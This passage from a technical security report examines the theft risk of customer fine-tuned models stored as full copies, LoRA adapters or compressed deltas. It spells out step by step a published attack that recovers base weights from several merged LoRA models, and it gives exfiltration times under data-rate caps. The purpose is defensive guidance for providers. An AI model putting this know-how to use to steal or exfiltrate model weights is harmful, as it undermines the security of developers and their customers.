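Meng and colleagues recommend the difference form because it lets many adapters share one base, which is a good reason for a provider with a shared base to choose it. A provider that uses this form should split the product into a new pair of matrices before saving. The new pair would produce the same change to the model without listing the starting values separately, though it would still give hints about the base's strongest directions.

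A PiSSA adapter exposes only a small share of a real model. In one of Meng and colleagues' tests, on Mistral 7B, the adapter had 168 million weights and the whole model had 7.2 billion. A model built from the strongest components alone would very probably work badly, because the thousands of weaker ones in each matrix also matter. Stealing more PiSSA adapters of the same rank would add little, since they all start from the same components.

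### When the thief also has the base

An adapter can't run without its base model, but this offers no protection if the base model's weights are public. The adapter file usually includes the base model's name, so a thief can download the base, add the adapter and run the customer's model. The thief can then learn as much as they could from a stolen merged model.

The same happens if someone steals a closed base separately, and one stolen base is enough to run every adapter trained on it. A thief who can't yet use an insurer's adapter could keep it until the base leaks or its developer publishes it. A provider whose adapters are stolen should therefore tell its customers even if the base is still safe.

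A thief can recover the base model without stealing the original file. One merged model and its adapter are enough, since subtracting the adapter from the merged model gives back the base. With several merged models, the thief may not need an adapter.

### Recovering the base from merged models

Horwitz and colleagues showed that a few merged LoRA models of one base can reveal the original weights. The attacker knows neither the base nor any of the separate adapters. For each matrix, merged model number i contains:

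```
W'_i  =  W + M_i
```

W is the same in every model, and M_i is the low-rank adapter product of model i. The attacker looks for a single W that leaves a low-rank remainder when subtracted from each model's weights.

A small example shows why several models help. Suppose each customer's fine-tuning changed only one row of a table, which is a rank-1 change:

```
Model 1         Model 2         Model 3
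3  1  2         2  1  0         2  1  0
1  3  2         0  3  4         1  3  2
0  4  1         0  4  1         3  4  1
```

With only the first two models, the thief can see that their top rows differ but can't tell which is original. With the third model, the thief can take the version of each row that appears twice and recover the base exactly, as (2, 1, 0), (1, 3, 2) and (0, 4, 1). Averaging the three models would give a wrong answer in every row.

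Real adapters change all the rows at once, so the attacker cannot simply vote. The method of Horwitz and colleagues alternates between two estimates:

1. Start with the average of all the merged models as a guess for W.
2. Subtract the guess from each model and keep only the strongest r singular components of the result. This is the new guess for that model's M_i.
3. Subtract each M_i from its model and average the results to get a better guess for W.
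4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop improving.

The program starts by assuming that every change has rank 1 and raises the rank when progress stalls. On Stable Diffusion, this brought more than 95% of the layers to a squared error of 10^-16 or less, compared with fewer than 40% without it. The attacker does not need to know the ranks beforehand. Subtracting one merged model from another cancels W, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. By combining these limits, the researchers found the correct ranks in all the hundreds of combinations they tried.

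They tested the attack on an image classifier called ViT, on Stable Diffusion and on the language model Mistral 7B. For Mistral they attacked models from two kinds of training, one on example conversations and one on preferences between answers. The table gives the typical squared error per weight:

| Base and training | Merged models used | One merged model | Plain average | Recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
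| ViT | 5 | 10^-4.6 | 10^-5.2 | 10^-15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 10^-6.9 | 10^-7.5 | 10^-17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, conversations | 12 | 10^-8.7 | 10^-9.3 | 10^-16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, preferences | 8 | 10^-9.9 | 10^-10.8 | 10^-22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. The recovered Stable Diffusion's pictures differed from the original's by 0.009 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned models' pictures. The attack needs no training data and never runs the model. It recovers Mistral 7B in under five minutes on a cluster of ordinary graphics cards.

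Higher ranks make the attack harder. With ViT and a fixed number of models, the squared error was below 10^-15 at rank 8. At rank 32, it was 10^-4.8 in one set of runs, which was no better than averaging, and 10^-9.6 in another. ViT's matrices are small, so a rank-32 change is large relative to them. The same rank would probably give much less protection in a large language model, and the attack on Mistral worked at rank 64.

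Providers often round stored weights to two or three significant digits, so a thief could not recover a base from them as precisely as in the table. The attack would probably still work, since the provider is likely to store the original base with similar rounding.

A provider should not treat five merged models as a safe limit, because Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer. They knew of no defence. According to Rane, Horwitz and other researchers later reconstructed family trees of fine-tuned models from the weights. A thief could use such a tree to sort unlabelled files by base model.

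A thief can already run each merged model, so recovering the base model adds less than the small recovery errors might suggest. The thief mainly gains the model as it was before fine-tuning, with any abilities that the customers' training had weakened. Horwitz and colleagues worried that attackers could undo a model's safety training, which is possible if the developer did that training with LoRA and several versions are available. In a customer fine-tuning service, however, the base model has normally had its safety training already, so recovering it removes the customers' changes but not the developer's safety training.

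The recovered base may be more valuable for use with the other stolen files than on its own. The thief could run every stolen adapter made for that base, including those of customers whose models the provider never merged. They could also subtract the base from each merged model to isolate what that customer's training changed, and run the membership tests that need the base for comparison.

### Averaging full fine-tunes

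The alternating method relies on each change having low rank, so it does not work on full fine-tunes. Horwitz and colleagues describe these as probably the hardest case and do not solve it. A thief with many full fine-tunes could still try averaging them, hoping that the customers' changes cancel out.

If the changes were independent and had no common direction, averaging n models would reduce the squared error by a factor of n, so averaging 100 models would make the typical error ten times smaller. Averaging five Stable Diffusion models reduced the squared error about fourfold, close to the predicted fivefold. Averaging 12 Mistral models also reduced it only about fourfold, because all 12 had trained on overlapping samples of the same conversations and the part of the change they shared did not cancel.

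The average of many similar fine-tunes therefore approaches the base weights plus whatever the customers' training had in common. *Model Stock* (2024) averages up to 50 models that differ only in their random starting conditions. As more models are included, the average moves towards a centre of the fine-tuned models, which differs from the base weights, and performs better at the task. Customers of a real service would have more varied data, but many might still train for similar things, such as short answers in a fixed format.

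The average of the fine-tuned models may be useful to a thief even if it differs from the base. *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining* (2022) proposes averaging fine-tuned models to make a new starting point for further training, ideally better than the original. But a thief who has one full fine-tune already has most of that value. Stolen adapters would also work less reliably with an approximate base than with the exact one.

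### The files in order of value

The table ranks the files by their value to a thief when the base model is closed. When the base model is open, the second column no longer matters, and an adapter is worth about as much as a complete copy. In every case, the thief also needs hardware to run the model.

| File | Base ability exposed if the base is closed | Customer information exposed | What else the thief needs: closed base | What else the thief needs: open base |
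|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several merged models of one base | All, if the thief can recover the base | Whatever each model has memorised, for every customer in the set | Nothing | Nothing |
| One full fine-tune or merged model | Nearly all | Whatever the model has memorised | Nothing | Nothing, but the public base strengthens membership tests |
| Intermediate checkpoint of a full fine-tune | Nearly all | Probably less if the checkpoint is early | Nothing | Nothing, but the public base strengthens membership tests |
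| Adapter with copied layers, or a PiSSA adapter | A small part of the weights, which does not run | As for an ordinary adapter | The rest of the base | The public base |
| Delta of a full fine-tune | Sizes and number of layers | Traces at first; as much as the full fine-tune once the thief has the base | The base | The public base |
| Ordinary adapter | Sizes and number of the adapted layers | Traces such as subject or dataset size; as much as a merged model once the thief has the base | The base, or many labelled adapters to read the traces | The public base |

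## Choosing between complete copies, adapters and compressed differences

A provider usually decides before training starts whether a customer's job will produce a complete copy, an adapter or a delta. Complete copies of a closed base model are worth the most to a thief and take up the most storage, so adapters and deltas are safer and cheaper to store. The reasons to choose complete copies are quality and speed.

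### How large the files are

The size of a complete copy is its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a complete copy takes up 141 GB.

An adapter of rank r has r × (d_in + d_out) parameters for each matrix it modifies, where d_in is the matrix's number of columns and d_out its number of rows. Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B has seven such matrices. Four belong to the attention part, which relates words to one another, and three to the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. At rank 16, the count is:

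```
Matrix               d_in      d_out      16 × (d_in + d_out)
Query               8,192      8,192          262,144
Key                 8,192      1,024          147,456
Value               8,192      1,024          147,456
Attention output    8,192      8,192          262,144
Gate                8,192     28,672          589,824
Up                  8,192     28,672          589,824
Down               28,672      8,192          589,824
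One layer                                   2,588,672
All 80 layers                             207,093,760
```

About 207 million parameters at two bytes each make a file of 0.41 GB, roughly 1/340 of the complete model.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and keeps four versions of each customer's model. As complete copies, the 4,000 files take up about 564 TB. As adapters, they take up about 1.7 TB, plus 0.14 TB for the base model they share. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapters made up 22% of 1,742 public model repositories sampled from Hugging Face, but 0.09% of the storage.

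The GPT-3 figures from the original LoRA paper are even more extreme, but they are now mainly of historical interest. A hundred of the paper's adapters and one base model would take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for 100 complete copies. Those adapters covered only attention matrices, and Thinking Machines later found that attention-only adapters give clearly worse results, even with the same number of parameters. Engineers now tend to adapt every matrix, often at a higher rank. At rank 64, the Llama adapter would take up 1.7 GB.

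Adapters are even larger for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward parts, because each part needs its own B and A matrices. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained a rank-64 adapter with about 8.9 billion parameters for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter would take up 17.8 GB, more than a complete 8-billion-parameter model. An auditor therefore can't identify adapters just by looking for small files.

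### Serving many customers from one base

Adapters also save memory on the machines that answer requests. S-LoRA, a serving system from 2023, collects requests from several customers into a batch and multiplies the whole batch by the shared base weights. It then computes each customer's small correction separately and adds it to that customer's result. Successors such as CaraServe build on this method, and the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang support it. A server with the 141 GB Llama base in memory would need another 41 GB to hold 100 rank-16 adapters, while 100 complete copies would need 14 TB in total.

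The extra step takes time, which matters when few requests arrive together. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the speed of S-LoRA and its own shared-base method on versions of Llama 2 7B. Both were slower than an ordinary model for a single request, but faster than separate models once two customers' requests arrived together. With 16 or more requests, the paper's own method answered each user over ten times faster than separate models would have.

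A complete copy has no such overhead, so it suits a customer whose traffic keeps whole servers busy. The provider can get the same speed from an adapter by merging it with the base model in the server's memory, without saving the merged model.

Adapters are also easy to remove. The provider can unload and delete one customer's file without touching the base or any other customer's model.

### How often an adapter is good enough

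An adapter's performance depends partly on how much the model has to learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts the capacity of full fine-tuning at 3.95 bits per parameter. If an adapter's parameters can store about as much, the rank-16 Llama adapter could hold about 820 million bits, or 100 MB. That is probably far more information than a few thousand customer examples contain.

Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, since each attempt at a problem may teach the model only whether the answer was right. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or roughly 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which should be enough to store that information. This would explain why the adapter did as well as a full fine-tune.

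For ordinary training on examples, the company's researchers tried several learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) at each rank. Lower-rank adapters ran out of capacity sooner. LoRA also did worse when each update used many examples, and raising the rank didn't help.

O'Neill and colleagues, at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, tested data closer to what a fine-tuning service receives. They used four real customer tasks and nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, training each on 5,000 examples for one epoch. They compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Full fine-tuning produced a loss equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model.

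The gap in loss also narrowed as models grew, from an average of 0.008 nats (the usual unit of loss) at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. In a separate test, increasing the adapter's rank beyond about 64 brought little further benefit. Compared with rank 64, rank 32 halved the adapter's size and raised the loss by at most 0.003 nats. These results are good evidence for adapters when customers have a few thousand examples.

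However, a small difference in loss doesn't guarantee a small difference in behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues confirmed that lower loss went with better graded answers, but only among runs that used the same model, data and training method. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a case where LoRA had lower loss than a full fine-tune (0.81 versus 0.89) but behaved much worse.

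Researchers trained models to guide customers through procedures with many branches, such as an insurance claim with 55 possible steps. In each test, a second model played the customer in 200 conversations, and a judge model scored how correctly the trained model had followed the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Steps in the procedure | Best LoRA score | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
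| Travel booking, 3-billion-parameter model | 14 | 2.54 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 8-billion-parameter model | 14 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 8-billion-parameter model | 55 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On the travel task, the LoRA models reached an ending in at least 95% of conversations, but often skipped steps or ended too early. With a different judge model, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction.

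The training settings may account for part of this failure. Dennis and colleagues tried only one LoRA learning rate. They argue that another wouldn't have helped, since the adapters had already reached their lowest loss and begun to overfit. LoRA software usually divides the adapter's output by its rank, which keeps the first updates about the same size at every rank. Dennis and colleagues chose a scaling factor that cancels this division, so their updates started larger at higher ranks. This might explain why travel scores fell from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128.

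*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how sensitive LoRA can be to the learning rate. In classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each at learning rates fixed in advance. The LoRA rate was the one Dennis and colleagues used for a different kind of model. Both methods worked best at a quarter of their original rates, which raised accuracy on validation data by 3.4 percentage points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. A provider should therefore try several learning rates before deciding that a customer needs a full fine-tune.

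Dennis and colleagues also found that the best possible rank-128 approximation of the full fine-tune's weight change captured only 43% to 51% of it, measured by squared size. An adapter of that rank therefore can't reproduce the change, but LoRA may reach a good result through a different one. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices. The poor conversations are therefore stronger evidence against LoRA here than the rank of the change is.

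Very large datasets are a clearer reason for full fine-tuning. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with a rank-512 LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, using the 14 million mathematics examples in OpenMathInstruct-2. The full fine-tune scored 88.9% on grade-school problems, against 74.4% for the adapter, and 61.2% on harder competition problems, against 49.8%. This comparison also used a single LoRA learning rate.

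Training a model on a new subject doesn't by itself rule out an adapter. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on newer text and tested its knowledge of events. High-rank adapters matched or slightly beat full training. In reinforcement learning, *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter achieved 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. The difference is less than one problem. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes similar results for LLaMA-7B trained on human preferences.

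Providers don't seem to need special versions of LoRA either. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA. With tuned learning rates, all reached peak scores within 1–2% of one another. A provider would therefore probably lose little by avoiding PiSSA, a variant whose files can contain part of the base model.

### Keeping a full fine-tune as a delta

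A provider can offer full fine-tuning without storing a complete copy of the weights for each customer, by keeping one well-guarded base model for all customers and a compressed difference from it for each one.

Turning the delta into an adapter after training doesn't work well, because the delta's information is spread over too many singular components. Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a full fine-tune that scored 22.7% on grade-school mathematics. Replacing the delta with a rank-128 approximation lowered the score to 17.8%, and further calibration lowered it to 11.8%. Their own method, BitDelta, scored 20.2% at the same file size.

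BitDelta stores only the sign of each change and one scale for the whole matrix. The scale starts as the average size of the changes, ignoring their signs. For a small matrix, the calculation looks like this:

```
Actual change        Signs       Scale       Rebuilt change
 0.3   -0.1          +   -        0.2         0.2   -0.2
-0.2    0.2          -   +                   -0.2    0.2
```

Each sign takes one bit to store, compared with 16 for a full weight. The software then adjusts the scales so the rebuilt model's outputs match those of the original fine-tune on 800 short samples of ordinary web text. This takes about ten minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

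For Llama 2 70B, BitDelta reduced a 138 GB model to a compressed difference of about 9 GB. The quality losses were small on models from that period. Llama 2 70B Chat's truthfulness score fell from 52.8 to 51.4 and its conversation score from 7.12 to 7.06 out of 10, while its mathematics score rose slightly.

More heavily fine-tuned models lose much more performance when compressed with BitDelta. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of different sizes and found that the average change in a weight rose from about 0.0005 with 100,000 examples to 0.0021 with 14 million. BitDelta's use of a single scale leaves larger errors when the changes are larger. It reduced the performance of five heavily trained models by an average of 56%. For the model trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, scores on grade-school mathematics fell from 88.9% to 39.2%.

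Their own method, D-QRELO, starts with the same signs and scale, then stores a low-rank correction for the error that remains. In the small example, the correction has rank 1 and restores the change exactly:

```
Actual change     Rebuilt from signs     Remaining error
 0.3   -0.1          0.2   -0.2             0.1   0.1
-0.2    0.2         -0.2    0.2             0     0
```

In a real matrix, the correction recovers only part of the error. The signs take up 1/16 as much space as a 16-bit model, so a D-QRELO file can't be smaller than that. Li and colleagues tested it at 1/8, with the file split equally between the signs and the correction. The average loss on the five models was 6%, compared with 14% for Delta-CoMe, the best earlier method they tested at that size. On grade-school mathematics, D-QRELO scored 84.8%, compared with 74.4% for an adapter with about the same number of parameters.

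The losses varied by model. A reasoning model based on Llama 8B fell from 44% to 24% on AIME 2024 problems, while one based on Qwen 32B fell only from 67.5% to 62.5%. A provider would therefore have to retest each customer's model after compressing it.

Li and colleagues write the total storage as (1 + ρK) × M. M is the size of one complete model, K is the number of fine-tunes, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the size of a compressed delta as a fraction of M. For the 4,000 Llama models at a ratio of 1/8:

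```
(1 + 1/8 × 4,000) × 141 GB  =  501 × 141 GB  =  about 71 TB
```

Customers with small datasets are the easiest to serve with BitDelta, but they are also the most likely to do well with an adapter. D-QRELO is more useful for customers whose datasets are too large for LoRA. Neither paper tests branching procedures like those of Dennis and colleagues.

### Compression that loses nothing

Some customers will insist on getting back exactly the model they tested. Wang and colleagues were told by Hugging Face that lossy compression was unacceptable for its model storage. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipLLM*, describe a lossless method based on XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. A common 16-bit format gives each weight one bit for its sign, eight for its rough size (the exponent) and seven for its precise digits:

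```
                     Sign   Exponent   Digits
Base weight           0     01111000   1110011     0.01483
Fine-tuned weight     0     01111000   1110110     0.01501
XOR                   0     00000000   0000101
```

ZipLLM computes the XOR of each fine-tuned weight and the corresponding base weight. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the result is mostly zeros, and an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Applying XOR to the base weight and the stored result recovers the fine-tuned weight exactly. ZipLLM also stores identical matrices only once (deduplication). Together, these steps cut storage for a sample of Hugging Face models by 54%.

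*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by choosing a reference for each matrix separately. The best reference is often another fine-tuned model. For five versions of one Qwen model, using only the original base as the reference saved 29% of storage, while choosing the best reference for each model saved 47%. Across 2,890 models, TensorDex saved 70.5%, compared with 53.4% for ZipLLM.

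These savings have a drawback for security. A matrix that serves as a reference has to be stored in full, so the store contains large parts of some customers' models, as well as everything needed to rebuild the others. A thief who copied the whole store would not need to steal a base model separately. Sharing references also makes one customer's file depend on another's, which complicates deletion.

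Deltas improve security only if the provider computes all of them against the guarded base and stores that base in a different access domain from the deltas. An access domain is all the storage that one set of credentials, keys or administrators can reach. The provider then loses some of the storage savings, as in the Qwen example.

The table compares the options for 4,000 versions of Llama 3.1 70B, assuming the lossless methods would save as much as they did on public models.

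| Stored form | Approximate total | Effect on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies | 564 TB | None |
| ZipLLM | 259 TB | None |
| TensorDex | 166 TB | None |
| D-QRELO at 1/8, with one base | 71 TB | 6% average loss on five heavily trained models |
| BitDelta, with one base | At least 35 TB | Small loss after light training, large loss after heavy training |
| Rank-16 adapters, with one base | 1.8 TB | Depends on the task, since the training method is different |

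### What a delta reveals without its base

A thief with a BitDelta file can see whether training raised or lowered each weight, and roughly how much each matrix changed. The size of these changes might also show whether the customer had a small or a very large dataset, since larger datasets produced larger changes in Li and colleagues' experiment. None of this gives the thief the base weights, because knowing that a weight went up doesn't show whether it started at 0.01 or −0.03.

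The layers that BitDelta leaves uncompressed are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues compressed only the matrices inside the model's main layers, not the embedding and output layers. In Llama 2 7B, those two layers have about 262 million weights and take up 0.52 GB of a delta file of about 1.2 GB. If the provider saves them as complete tables, anyone who steals the file gets a close copy of the base model's tables. The provider should subtract the base from these layers too, even if it doesn't compress the result.

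An XOR file can reveal a few bits of the base model's weights to someone who steals it. Suppose training moved a weight by the smallest possible step, and the XOR is all zeros except for a final 1111. The two versions of the weight must then end in 0111 and 1000, so the thief knows that the base weight ended in one of them. But the sign and exponent normally cancel out, and without them the thief can't tell even the approximate size of the weight.

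A full delta can also contain a faint copy of the base. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a common decay setting of 0.01, 1,000 steps shrink the weights by about 0.02%, so the delta includes the base multiplied by −0.0002. For typical weights, this is about 100 times smaller than the average change Li and colleagues measured with 100,000 examples, so the other changes in a single delta would hide it. Averaging thousands of deltas from the same base could make it easier to detect. A provider that plans to store many deltas can avoid this by turning off weight decay.

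### How complete copies come back

A provider that chooses adapters or deltas can still accumulate complete copies, most simply by merging an adapter for speed or convenience and saving the result. Dennis and colleagues, for example, merged their adapters before testing so that they would run as fast as the full fine-tunes. One saved merge of the Llama model takes up as much space as 340 rank-16 adapters. Serving software should merge only in memory, and the provider can set an alert for any new file about the size of the base model.

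Full fine-tuning creates another opportunity for mistakes because the provider has to create a complete copy of the fine-tuned model before compressing it. BitDelta also needs that copy to calibrate its scales. The provider should check that the delta rebuilds a working model, then delete the complete copy and any complete intermediate checkpoints.

Serving caches can also accumulate rebuilt models, because a server has to expand a lossless delta before it can run the model. If 300 of the 4,000 models are in use on two machines each, the caches could hold 600 complete copies, or about 85 TB, even though the main store contains only deltas. The caches may not be worth the risk, because rebuilding a model can be fast. The faster version of Lan and colleagues' system rebuilt 28 GB per second on a large server with all the data in memory. At that speed, rebuilding the Llama model would take about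 five seconds, plus the time to fetch the files.

Changing the base can orphan adapters and deltas, leaving them without the weights they were made for. If the new base has matrices of the same size, an old adapter may load without an error and give worse answers. An XOR file combined with the wrong base gives neither the old model nor a properly updated one. Each registry entry should include the fingerprint of the exact base, and the software should block loading the file with any other. The provider also has to keep the old base for as long as customers need files that depend on it. Losing that base would disable all of those customers' models, so it needs a backup, which is another complete copy that must be protected.

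### What remains in memory

With adapters or deltas, a provider doesn't have to keep a complete copy of each fine-tuned model in permanent storage, but the machines that answer requests still need complete weights in memory. How many complete models they hold depends on how the provider serves them. An XOR delta has to be turned back into a complete model before it can run, so a machine that serves eight customers this way holds eight complete models in memory.

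Adapters and lossy deltas can run beside a shared base without being expanded. Li and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a single 80 GB graphics card. Eight complete models did not fit, while 16 D-QRELO deltas and their shared base took up 63 GB. Sharing leaves only one complete model on each machine, the original base, but someone who can read the machine's memory can take it along with every adapter or delta loaded beside it.

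## Estimating how much extra copies raise the risk of theft

To estimate how much extra copies of a closed model raise the risk of theft, it is better to start with who can read them than with how many there are. Each copy gives a thief another target, but the count is a poor guide to the risk because a single break-in may expose one file or thousands.

### Independent copies and shared break-ins

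Suppose a thief has a probability p of stealing any given copy in a year. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, so losing one copy makes losing another no more likely. The chance that a provider with n copies loses at least one is then:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The table uses a p of 0.1%, which is an invented figure for illustration, as are all the probabilities below.

| Independent copies | Chance of losing at least one in a year |
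|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 98% |

By this estimate, the provider with 4,000 complete Llama models in the earlier example would almost certainly have at least one stolen within a year. But stored copies are rarely independent. If all 4,000 files are in one storage account, a thief needs the administrator's password to take any of them, and can take them all with it. The files are therefore in one access domain, so the chance of a theft stays near 0.1%. With three domains that share no credentials, keys or administrators, it is about 0.3%. The formula still works if n is the number of domains.

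A real value for p is hard to find. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report rated how feasible each type of attack would be for attackers of different strengths, which is not a yearly probability. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of storing models than for predicting a theft.

### Sorting copies into domains

The insurer's full fine-tune left 12 complete copies. They might fall into four domains:

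| Domain | Copies | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training machines | 1 | Training software and its engineers |
| Model stores in both regions | 5 | Storage administrators |
| Serving machines | 2 | Serving software and its operators |
| Backup store | 4 | Backup administrators |

At 0.1% each, the four domains have a combined risk of 0.4%, a third of the figure for 12 independent copies.

Domains can overlap. If one senior administrator's account can reach all four, that account is a fifth way in and raises the total risk to about 0.5%. A software flaw common to all four would have a similar effect. The four still can't be counted as a single domain with a risk of 0.1%, because a thief could break into the backup store alone.

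Some domains are also less secure than others. If the backup store's risk is 1% and the other three stay at 0.1% each, the total is 1.3%, and perfect security in those three would only reduce it to 1%. Anthropic has this problem with the cloud companies that run its models. It expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

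Splitting files among more domains limits how many customers' secrets one break-in exposes, but it raises the chance that the base model is stolen. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each with a full fine-tune. If all the files are in one domain with a 0.1% chance of a break-in each year, that is also the chance of losing the base, and a break-in exposes every customer. If the files are split among ten domains with the same risk, each holding 100 customers' files, a break-in exposes only 100 customers, but the chance of losing the base rises to about 1% because a thief can get it from any one file. The average number of customers exposed per year is the same either way. Complete copies of a closed base therefore belong in as few domains as possible. Ordinary adapters can be spread across many, since stealing one doesn't expose the base.

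### People and programs that can read the weights

The risk for each domain depends largely on how many people and programs can read its files. If a thief has a 0.01% chance per year of taking over any one reader's credentials, the annual risk is about 0.1% for a domain with 10 readers and 2% for one with 200. Extra copies often add readers, because each new store has its own administrators, monitoring tools and backup software.

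People who can only send requests to a model are not readers in this sense. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but ai.rud.is reports that they did not get any weights.

Experts disagree about how far to reduce the number of people who can read the weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people work with a model through software that makes copying the weights difficult, since most uses don't require free access to the file.

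### RAND's advice on where to keep copies

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system could probably stop. The levels apply to customer fine-tuning, which RAND treats as part of running a model for the public.

| Level | Attackers | Rules for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in cloud data centres, with a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Only on servers, and on a limited number of monitored systems |
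| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | In a small number of centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Completely cut off from outside networks, except for production use |

Starting at SL2, RAND advises companies to centralise copies of the weights, and it calls this step critical because many other controls depend on it. A company at SL2 may still have untracked copies on its internal network, for example because a researcher moved one to another server. The same rules apply to those copies, so the company must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly.

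At SL3, staff can no longer make extra copies themselves, although the company may keep separate copies for training, research and production. A fine-tuning service can meet this rule if only its own software creates the customers' models, and only in approved stores. RAND also requires weights to be stored on dedicated machines, which do not run less secure applications or serve other organisations. This requirement is harder to meet on a public cloud.

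The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. They disagreed more about the higher ones, and RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

Other guidance also focuses on control over copies. A separate list of controls from RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, isolated storage for weights and regular backups in secure locations. Backups add copies, so this advice is consistent with centralising only if the backups are as well guarded as the main store. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to account for every copy rather than to have fewer. None of these documents sets a maximum number.

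### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are far larger than almost anything else that leaves a serving system, so a provider can make them harder to steal by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold them and setting an alarm for unusual traffic. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits like these in May 2025. It aims to set them so low that a thief who has already broken into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

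The protection depends on the size of the file. At a cap of 10 megabytes per second, chosen here for illustration, a thief would need this long:

| File | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| A very large model | 2 TB | 2.3 days |
| Complete copy of Llama 3.1 70B | 141 GB | 3.9 hours |
| Compressed delta at 1/8 of that size | 17.6 GB | 29 minutes |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.41 GB | 41 seconds |

A thief could shorten these times by rounding the weights to fewer digits, at some cost in quality.

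Customers' complete copies make the cap harder to set because the provider has legitimate reasons to move them. Suppose it deploys 20 customers' models to a second region each day. If each model is a complete copy of the Llama model, the transfers total 2.8 TB a day, an average of 33 megabytes per second. The provider would have to raise the cap or exempt this traffic, and one stolen copy would add only 5% to the day's total. If the provider stored the 20 models as adapters instead, they would total about 8 GB, and a stolen complete copy would be easy to detect because it would be 17 times the normal daily traffic.

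The provider still has to send the base to each new region, but it can schedule this in advance. For any complete copies that must move regularly, it can allow transfers only between named stores on its own network and apply the strict cap to everything else. Each destination store also needs a cap, because otherwise a thief could move a copy there over the permitted route and then send it out.

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect an individual adapter. One stolen adapter would look much like any of the day's 20 deployments. Copying all 4,000 adapters from the earlier example would take nearly two days at the capped rate, so the alarm might still catch someone who tried. Customers with sensitive training data must rely mainly on the provider's control over who can read the files.

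Some of RAND's experts called these limits extremely useful and thought they need not interfere much with legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt it. How a provider stores customer models affects which group is right, because a provider whose traffic is mostly adapters and text can set a much lower cap.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Anthropic's limits work. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists them first among ten notable controls and describes them as making theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The limits were still on the list in August, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. The controls are also not meant to stop state attackers with new attack methods, or insiders who can access the systems that process weights.

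Anthropic is now trying stronger separation. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototypes and planned to deploy inference systems, which run trained models, in isolated environments "in the near future". It aims to complete most of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

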